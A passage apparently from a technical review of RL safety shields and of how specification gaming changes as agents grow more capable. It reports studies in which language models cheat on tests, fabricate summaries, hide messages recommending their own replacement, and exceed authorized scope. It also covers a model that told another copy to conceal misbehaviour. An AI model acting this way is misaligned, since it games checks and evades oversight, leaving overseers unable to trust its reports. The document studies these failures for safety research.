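An invented example shows how much the damage from a model error depends on the agent. A delivery robot can reach its destination by a long path or by a ledge that takes 10 steps to cross. The shield allows a route if the predicted chance of falling is at most 5%. Its model assumes a 0.4% chance of slipping off at each step, so the predicted risk of crossing is $1 - 0.996^{10} \approx 3.9\%$, and the shield allows the ledge. The true slip rate is 3%, so the real risk is $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$.

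The designers reward the robot for speed and rely on the shield to prevent falls, so falling does not reduce the robot's reward. An agent that maximizes this reward takes the ledge every time and falls in 26% of episodes. An agent that takes the ledge in one episode out of 50 falls in about 0.5% of episodes, far below the limit, although the shield's model is just as wrong. Engineers who tested the shield with this second agent for 200 episodes would expect one fall, and about a third of the time they would see none.

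The example depends on the reward not penalizing falls. If the penalty for each fall were more than four times the gain from a crossing, an agent that learned from real crossings would stop using the ledge.

More generally, suppose the agent has $N$ options. Let $d_i$ be the fraction of the time it chooses option $i$, and let $e_i$ be the amount by which the model underestimates that option's risk. The average risk that the shield fails to predict is then

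$$\sum_i d_i e_i = \bar{e} + N\,\mathrm{Cov}(d, e),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over all options. An agent that chose uniformly at random would face only $\bar{e}$. The covariance is positive when the agent favors the options whose risk the model underestimates. An optimizer chooses its options by reward, so model errors matter most where they coincide with reward. A test that checks the model's average accuracy over all options measures $\bar{e}$ and misses the rest.

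On the ledge, the error and the reward coincide by accident. But a shield can make such coincidences more common, because it removes the rewarding options whose danger the model recognizes. Suppose there are 100 fast routes, 90 of them dangerous, and 100 slow routes, 10 of them dangerous. The model recognizes every safe route and 90% of the dangerous ones, so it is wrong about only 10 of the 200. The shield blocks the routes that the model classifies as dangerous, which leaves 19 fast routes, 9 of them dangerous, and 91 slow routes, 1 of them dangerous. An agent rewarded for speed therefore chooses from a set that is almost half dangerous. If fast and slow routes were equally dangerous to begin with, the two remaining sets would be equally safe.

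### Planners' models and shields' models

Optimizers have long exploited errors in models, first in hand-written simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes an attempt to evolve a controller that brakes landing aircraft gently. The search produced a braking force too large for the computer's memory to hold, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfect.

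Learned models have the same weakness. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues reported in 2018 that policies trained inside a learned model of the environment tended to exploit regions where the model had little training data. To counter this, they trained several models and checked that the policy improved across them.

Janner, Fu and colleagues found in 2019 that the problem of policies exploiting model errors could be small. They trained policies on short model-generated runs that branched off from real experience. For a simulated hopping robot, the returns that the model predicted closely tracked the actual ones.

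In all of these cases the model supplied the score, so the search directly pursued gains that existed only in the model. A shield's model only determines which actions are available, so the agent has an incentive to exploit an error only if the wrongly permitted action increases its reward in the real environment. Many errors are therefore harmless. Errors that block safe actions only reduce performance.

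Errors in a shield's model that benefit the agent are harder to notice than errors a planner exploits in its own model. The planner does worse in reality than it predicted, and its developers can see the discrepancy. An agent that benefits from a shield's error receives real reward, and if the reward doesn't include the harm, its performance looks normal. The agent doesn't need to know the shield's model, since it can discover by trial and error that the ledge is unblocked and fast.

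The distinction disappears if the agent and the shield share a model. In He and colleagues' "latent shielding", the agent learns a model of its environment from experience and trains on simulated runs inside it. The shield uses the same model to simulate where an action might lead. It follows the agent's own policy in these simulations to focus computation on likely futures. If the model omits a hazard, neither the agent's training nor the shield's check will account for it.

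### Robust and optimistic shields

Recent work tries to bound the error instead of relying on a single estimate. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range consistent with the data, such as 10% to 30%.

Brorholt and colleagues call a shield robust if it assumes the worst case and optimistic if it assumes the best case. If an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30%, and the application allows at most 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. If the true risk is 25%, the optimistic shield has allowed an action that exceeds the limit. If it is 15%, the robust shield has blocked an acceptable action.

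The robust choice can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the ranges, because at the start of training the ranges are wide and almost every action looks unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the shield fall back on the actions closest to the safest available one, and let the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps when it explores at random.

Even then, robust shields didn't always produce safer policies. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early. More data made that route look safer than the unexplored alternatives, and the robust shield then kept the agent on it. High-reward states also came to look safer, because the agent visited them more often and so narrowed their ranges. Reward can therefore influence the shield's estimates as well as the agent's choices.

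Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for offline data, meaning a fixed set of records that someone collected earlier. For each transition they take an estimate of its probability and add a margin on both sides of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in the data from that state, and $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance that the range misses the true value. Their shield then allows an action only if its worst-case risk is below a limit $\theta$, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The theorem states that an action the shield allows in a state $s$ also meets the limit in the true environment with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

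$$\Pr\big(Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of staying safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The proof divides $\delta$ among all the transitions, so every range is correct at once with probability $1-\delta$. If each of 1,000 ranges were correct with probability 90%, about 100 would be wrong, and an optimizing agent might settle on exactly those. With a joint guarantee of 90%, there is a 90% chance that none of the ranges is wrong.

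The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action within the limit. It also does not account for risk the agent has already taken, so the total risk of a run can exceed $\theta$, as with the typical probabilistic shield described earlier.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, removes the second limitation with a violation budget. The shield tracks how much risk is still allowed for the rest of the run, and it permits a choice only if the worst-case expected budget afterwards is no larger than the current one. Every policy that complies then keeps the total risk within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges.

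### What the intervals leave out

These ranges cover sampling error, the error from seeing too few examples of the environment that produced the data. If the environment later changes, more data can make matters worse.

Suppose the 0.4% slip rate for the ledge came from one slip in 250 recorded steps. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use, runs from about 0.01% to 2.2% per step. At 2.2%, a crossing fails 20% of the time, so a robust shield blocks the ledge. Now suppose engineers record 25,000 steps, all on dry days, and count 100 slips. The interval narrows to 0.33–0.49%, the worst-case risk of a crossing falls to 4.8%, and the robust shield allows the ledge. If the slip rate in the rain is 3%, the extra dry-day data have removed the protection that the wider interval provided.

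Transitions missing from the model are a more basic problem. Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designers know which transitions exist and lack only their probabilities. A transition the designers leave out gets a probability of exactly zero instead of a range, so even the worst case over the ranges omits it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also notes that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model's transition graph differs from the real one.

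Sampling can't prove that a transition is impossible because, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, a possible event may never happen even in a large number of trials. The usual workaround is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. If an action has led to the same state every time and the accepted chance of error is 1 in 1,000, their formula requires about 760 trials to exclude other outcomes when the assumed minimum is 1%, and about 7,600 when it is 0.1%. But the assumption can be false, for example if a gust blows a robot off a ledge once in a million steps.

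Some shields start without a list of transitions. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build the model from the agent's experience and update the shield regularly. Their shield can block an action the agent has never tried if the learned model treats it as similar to one that went badly. It allows other untried actions, because blocking them would stop the agent from learning. The shield significantly reduced undesired events in training. But a more capable agent could find more actions that resemble nothing in the record, which the shield would allow by default.

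The intervals also can't correct for a shield that misreads the current state or a model that omits a harmful kind of state.

### Experiments with inaccurate models

In the closest thing to a direct test, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built some shields from a single estimate of each probability and others from a range, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small to moderate samples, the single-estimate shields frequently missed the required level of safety, and their agents often still earned high rewards, for instance in versions of Pacman. The range-based shields met the requirement, though they sometimes couldn't be built when there was too little data.

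This fits the ledge example, since the agents did well by their own score while the shield's errors let them take too much risk. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers measured safety over 15 episodes for each of three training runs, too few to detect rare violations. Their comparison also doesn't separate errors on rewarding routes from errors elsewhere.

He et al. compared a shield that used a learned model with one that used the true simulator. In randomly generated grid worlds, an unshielded agent entered unsafe squares 33.7 times per test episode on average, an agent with the learned shield 4.5 times, and an agent with the simulator-based shield never. The learned shield, though inaccurate, was much better than none. Its remaining 4.5 violations can't all be attributed to model error, because it also sampled only some possible futures and looked only two steps ahead.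 Entering an unsafe square also reduced the agent's reward, which gave it a reason to avoid the squares that the shield missed.

No published experiment seems to have trained increasingly capable agents behind a shield with a known, fixed error built into its model. Such an experiment could place the same error on a rewarding route in one condition and on an unrewarding route in another. If the covariance argument is right, violations should rise with capability in the first condition and stay flat or fall in the second.

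## How specification gaming changes as agents become more capable

The closest existing evidence on how capability affects exploitation comes from agents that pursue flawed scores or follow flawed task rules.

An agent games a task only if its available actions include an exploit, it finds that exploit, and it then uses it. Let $o$ be the share of tasks in which an exploit is available, $f$ the chance that the agent finds an available exploit, and $u$ the chance that it uses one it has found. The rate of gaming is

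$$r = o \cdot f \cdot u.$$

Here $f$ is an ability, $u$ is a tendency, and $o$ depends largely on which actions the designers allow. Suppose every task contains an exploit. A weak agent that finds 10% of the exploits and uses 50% of those has a gaming rate of 5%. A stronger agent that finds 40% and uses 10% of those has a rate of 4%. The stronger agent looks slightly better, but if a new prompt or further training led it to use 50% of the exploits it finds, its rate would rise to 20%.

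The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is about agents that maximize their score, so it effectively sets $u$ to 1 whenever the exploit scores highest. This assumption fits agents trained from scratch on a single reward better than it fits language models, which also learn from human writing and feedback.

### Larger networks, finer actions and longer training

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents from scratch on each proxy, then measured the agents' performance on the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

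| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalizes health costs too little | No | No |
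| Pandemic | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions.

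In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and its proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average even though the driver never arrives. For example, with invented numbers, if nine cars are on the highway and a tenth merges, all ten might drive at 20 m/s. If the tenth stops on the ramp, the other nine might drive at 25 m/s, for an average of 22.5 m/s over all ten.

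The pandemic and insulin results are less clear examples of harm. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the patient's total cost. At the assumed prices ($1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin), preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks used more extra insulin than that for each visit they prevented, though many patients would still prefer their treatment.

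Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, with network size fixed, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell, so finer control can make gaming worse even without a larger network. More accurate infection data in the pandemic simulation lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised and then lowered the true reward. Testing only one dimension of capability can therefore miss problems that appear along another.

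Some of the added capability was simply useful. Agents that Pan and colleagues rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as their networks grew, and they also earned more points in the ordinary game. (A few instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running.)

The sudden shifts matter most for a fixed safety specification, because good behavior in networks below a threshold doesn't show how larger ones will behave. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in almost every case, including cases where the agents gamed the proxy, so a positive correlation is only weak evidence that an agent is behaving as intended. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Every detector they report in detail scored below 60% on at least one task, where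 guessing would score 50%.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested language models in eight settings.

Three of the settings involve code or a command line. In the data-entry setting, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. The model games the task if it invents a summary without reporting the missing article. The other two, one easy and one hard, pose programming problems with one faulty test, and the model games them by writing code that passes all the tests, including the faulty one.

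The other five settings do not involve programming. A sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, and a customer-service agent can withhold the link to its feedback form from angry customers. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt states that a wrong or undesirable answer will score highly.

Most of these exploits are easy to carry out. The researchers chose them so that models of very different strength could all show whether they tend to cheat. The suite therefore mostly measures $u$ and gives less information about $f$.

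To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models in which the developer had trained the second from the first: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The later model gamed more in every pair, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%, so a 10% rate would rise to between 13% and 27%. The smallest increases were 32% for OLMo and 56% for DeepSeek. The earlier OLMo model had already been trained on outputs from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it may have picked up some of their behavior.

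Gaming rose by 301% on average in the coding settings, compared with 43% in the others. All of these models were trained on math and coding problems with automatic checks. They could have learned particular exploits there or a style of reasoning that leads to exploits, but the study's results don't show which.

Some of the increase reflects ability, since the earlier models often made too little progress in the data-entry setting to be able to cheat. The later models also wrote more often about features of the task that made cheating possible, for example, that an answer could score well without the article. But the later models write out more of their reasoning in general, so the earlier ones may have noticed the same things without mentioning them.

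Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. The researchers tested six models at low and high reasoning effort, which for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). All six gamed more at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model still gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. With no reasoning, the two Claude models gamed at least as much as they did at any other reasoning level.

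Across developers, gaming was not closely related to capability. Grok 4 gamed the most, more than the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed the least. All of these models date from 2025, and the suite has no long programming projects or computer-use tasks, two areas where developers now use agents heavily.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing gaming through the prompt. One gave the model a way out, such as a command to stop if it thought the task was impossible. This greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their gaming. It worked best in the data-entry setting, where the gaming rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

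In the other method, the researchers told the model not to use the specific exploit that the setting contained. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the programming settings. The researchers knew the exploit in advance because they had planted it, and they expect such prohibitions to work less well in real use, where designers don't know every exploit.

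### Cheating by the models of 2026

Newer measurements point in the same general direction, with large differences between models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compares successive models on several benchmarks and finds that rates of reward hacking generally rose from one release to the next, though not always between releases close together. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the results were:

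| Older model | Rate | Newer model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.49% | Claude Opus 5 | 4.48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.49% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.28% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.82% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks on which the model broke the rules in at least one attempt. The percentages match 1, 2 and 3 tasks out of 67 for the Claude models, and 1 and 10 out of 78 for the GPT models. If those are the counts, the increases for Claude amount to one or two tasks and could easily be chance, while the increase for GPT is much harder to explain by chance.

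The comparison also did not hold constant agents' access to the network or to a project's version history, where solutions can sometimes be found. Some of the change may therefore come from $o$, the available exploits. The paper presents the rates as a description of successive releases, not as a fixed property of each model.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time.

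| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

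Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by METR's usual rule, Sol was about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This ranking doesn't show that the model that cheats most is less capable than others, because the rule counts cheating as failure and so makes frequent cheaters look weaker. Suppose a model could honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks, but it cheats on 20 of those and on 20 that it couldn't solve. It scores 40 if cheating counts as failure and 80 if cheating counts as success. A plot of gaming against capability will therefore show a more negative relationship under the first rule than under the second, even though the models' honest abilities are the same.

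OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, according to the trade publication R&D World. Outside testing, agents acted beyond their authorized scope in several widely reported hacking incidents in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives these incidents as one reason for growing concern about autonomous agents.

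Experiments on task difficulty show why an agent's ability to cheat and its tendency to cheat need separate measurements. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games with planted exploits, and in most cases harder games led to more cheating. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports less cheating on harder programming problems, which it attributes to the exploits also being harder to carry out. The two results are compatible if difficulty makes agents more inclined to cheat but lowers their chance of success when the exploit gets harder too. A more capable agent would find both the honest route and the exploit easier, so neither experiment shows whether it would cheat more or less.

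*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also reports that when agents kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started cheating tended to continue. Discovering one way to cheat can therefore raise the rate of cheating on many later tasks, so tests that reset the agent after every task may underestimate how often it would cheat in long use.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues expect that as agents become more capable, their exploits will progress from using superficial features, such as long answers, to tampering with the evaluator's environment. They use this progression to organize existing findings and did not measure it.

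Marklund and colleagues prove their information bound for the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment completely and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designers fix a proxy $\hat r$ in advance, and it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best expected value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. An example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the value of a highly capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designers want. This value has average $\overline V$ and standard deviation $\overline\sigma$, and they expect both to be close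 to zero because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

Let $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ be the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem states that the agent can avoid catastrophe only if

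$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\Big).$$

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two weighted coins, one weighted by the required level of safety and the other by the level an arbitrary goal would achieve. It increases as safe outcomes become rarer, and in typical cases it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

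Designers fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can bring about, so ranking a safe outcome first is not enough. Suppose each outcome is attainable with probability 1 in 100. The agent effectively goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an attainable outcome, which on average is the hundredth. The proxy therefore has to rank safe outcomes in roughly the first hundred places.

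The bound can be easy or hard to meet, depending on the numbers. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the second factor is only about 4 bits. Even if the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which designers could supply. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single one might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes would need to be specified. The claim that the requirement is impractical rests on these rough guesses.

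The proof assumes that the values designers place on different outcomes are independent of each other and of what the environment makes possible. The second assumption seems doubtful for people, whose preferences mostly concern things that can happen. In the version that allows generalization within groups of similar outcomes, the multiplier depends on how attainable a whole group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that the multiplier stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems reasonable for narrow groups, but a broad group is more likely to contain something the agent can reach, which would lower the bound.

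One example of a failure is close to the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern. A coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, since it would struggle to get any change accepted.

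The theorem isn't stated for shields, but it roughly extends to them. If a shield rules out certain outcomes, the score and the shield together act like a single proxy that ranks those outcomes last, so the bound applies to their combined information. A shield that removes whole categories of action also limits what the agent can bring about.

Limiting the agent is the subject of their Goldilocks' Law. Instead of letting the agent maximize the proxy outright, they penalize it for moving away from a default distribution $P_0$ over policies:

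$$\hat P_\lambda = \arg\max_{P}\Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{proxy reward}] - d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)\Big).$$

A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. According to the theorem, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ give a result better than $V_0$ no matter how few bits the designers can convey, provided the default policies aren't all certain to be equally good.

An invented example shows how this works. Out of 1,000 default policies, 499 are useful, with a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. Another 500 do nothing and score 0 on both. The last is a disastrous loophole with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 10. The solution to the formula weights each policy by $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy reward}}$, which gives:

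| Optimization strength $\lambda$ | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 92% | −0.87 |

A little optimization mostly shifts weight from useless policies to useful ones, while further optimization shifts it to the loophole. Developers already limit optimization in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. However, the theorem only establishes that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, and designers who can't measure a policy's true value would have trouble finding that $\lambda$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is well below the one at which the loophole takes over.

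Marklund and colleagues also leave open how the result applies to deployed models, whose parameters no longer change and which may not maximize any fixed objective. The theorem assumes that the agent uses every exploit that raises its score, and the evidence on language models casts more doubt on this assumption than on the others.

### Why more capable agents might game less

A more capable agent can often do the task properly, so it gains less by cheating. It may also understand better what a rule or test is for. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, measures reward hacking as the gap between a model's results on tests it can see and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller. The paper infers that stronger models are better at working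 out what the visible tests were meant to check.

The difference never reached zero, even for the strongest models. The measure mixes cheating with incompetence, because a weak model that honestly tries to build the software but gets only the tested parts working would also show a large difference. The paper ranks general capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and calls this a coarse proxy. Still, the result fits the gap inequality.

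The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents used exploits in tasks that involve tools. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither used an exploit. Three models with lower success rates, between 76.1% and 82.0%, had exploit rates of 0.6% to 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples, had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. Later measurements on Terminal-Bench found some violations by newer Claude models, but the tasks and definitions differ, so the results can't be compared directly.

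These differences suggest that training affects $u$ at least as much as general capability does. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and describing the situation as stressful made little difference. In *Countdown-Code*, some models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but others did not. Developers can therefore produce capable models that rarely cheat in a given kind of test. A low cheating rate does not show whether such a model has learned the purpose of a rule or only avoids the exploits it saw in training.

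There is also some reason to expect agents' ability to find exploits to grow faster than their understanding of what people want. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and agents learn to satisfy those checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that models were still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR's staff judged that none of the model-designed evaluations were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task tests whether a model understands the purpose of a prohibition, so this is indirect evidence at best.

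Falling rates of gaming would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. In one incident OpenAI had shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR says it might become more concerned if later models appeared much better behaved, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

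## What an agent learns from being blocked

A shield restricts an agent's actions but doesn't change its objective. When the water tank's shield blocks the valve from opening at 95 liters, the controller continues to earn its reward for saving energy, and that reward has no term for overflow. The agent may still learn something about overflow by training behind the shield. If it learned to avoid the harm the shield exists to prevent, it might also avoid harmful plans that the shield permits.

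### Training with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all the apples of its own color first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield computes the chance of a collision soon and blocks any corridor where that chance exceeds a limit.

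The researchers trained four agents for 270,000 steps, with rewards of 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. One agent had no shield and one had a shield with a limit of 1%. The other two had "informed" shields, with limits of 1% and 50%, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield.

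| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Shield, 1% | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, no agent lost a game to a collision, so how the agents had trained hardly mattered. With the shield off, the agent that had trained without one won 43 fewer games, and the other three won between 143 and 208 fewer. The researchers also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield and count the collisions. By this measure, the agent that trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions best.

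The agent with the plain shield never crashed, so it never received the −100 that would have lowered its estimate of a dangerous corridor's value. The −100 for blocked actions was meant to fix this and helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early. The agent received it when it tried to enter a corridor that could lead to a collision, perhaps several moves later, while the agent without a shield lost its 100 points at the collision itself. The researchers did not test this explanation.

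The shielded agents also concentrated more on cutting off the opponent than on collecting apples and keeping away from it. Cutting it off is the riskier way to win, but presumably they favored it because the shield removed most of the risk. However, the table covers only one trained policy per setting, so some of the differences could come from chance in training.

In robotics, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found the same dependence. Their shield is a safety filter, the roboticists' term for a shield that adjusts an unsafe action as little as possible. A simulated robot earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle. They trained it in four ways, ten times each:

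- Without a filter, it never learned to reach the goal.
- With a filter, it learned to reach the goal, but it drove through the obstacle when the researchers switched the filter off. Its own estimates assigned a high value to positions inside the obstacle.
- With a penalty for deviating from the filter's advice, but no actual blocking, it learned neither task.
- With a filter that faded out over the course of training, it learned both.

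The last method probably worked because the filter first let the robot learn where the goal was, and the robot then learned about the obstacle by losing points for real collisions as the filter weakened.

### What a correction penalty teaches

Many developers keep the filter on during training and penalize the agent whenever the filter has to correct it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, use the reward

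$$r^{\alpha}_k = r_k - \alpha\,\lVert u_k - u_k^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the ordinary reward at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action the agent proposed, $u_k^{\text{safe}}$ is the action the filter carried out, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty addresses a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. Suppose a filter limits a robot to 2 m/s. Proposals of 3 m/s and 10 m/s both result in 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so without the penalty the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is 1 for proposing 3 m/s and 64 for proposing 10 m/s, which gives the agent a reason to propose speeds closer to the limit.

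Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight path. They set the position limits 5% inside the path, so perfect tracking would have violated them. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
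| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with small penalties depended on the filter so heavily that they could barely fly without it. Larger penalties removed this dependence. Every agent broke the limits once the filter was off, but those trained with larger penalties did so less often.

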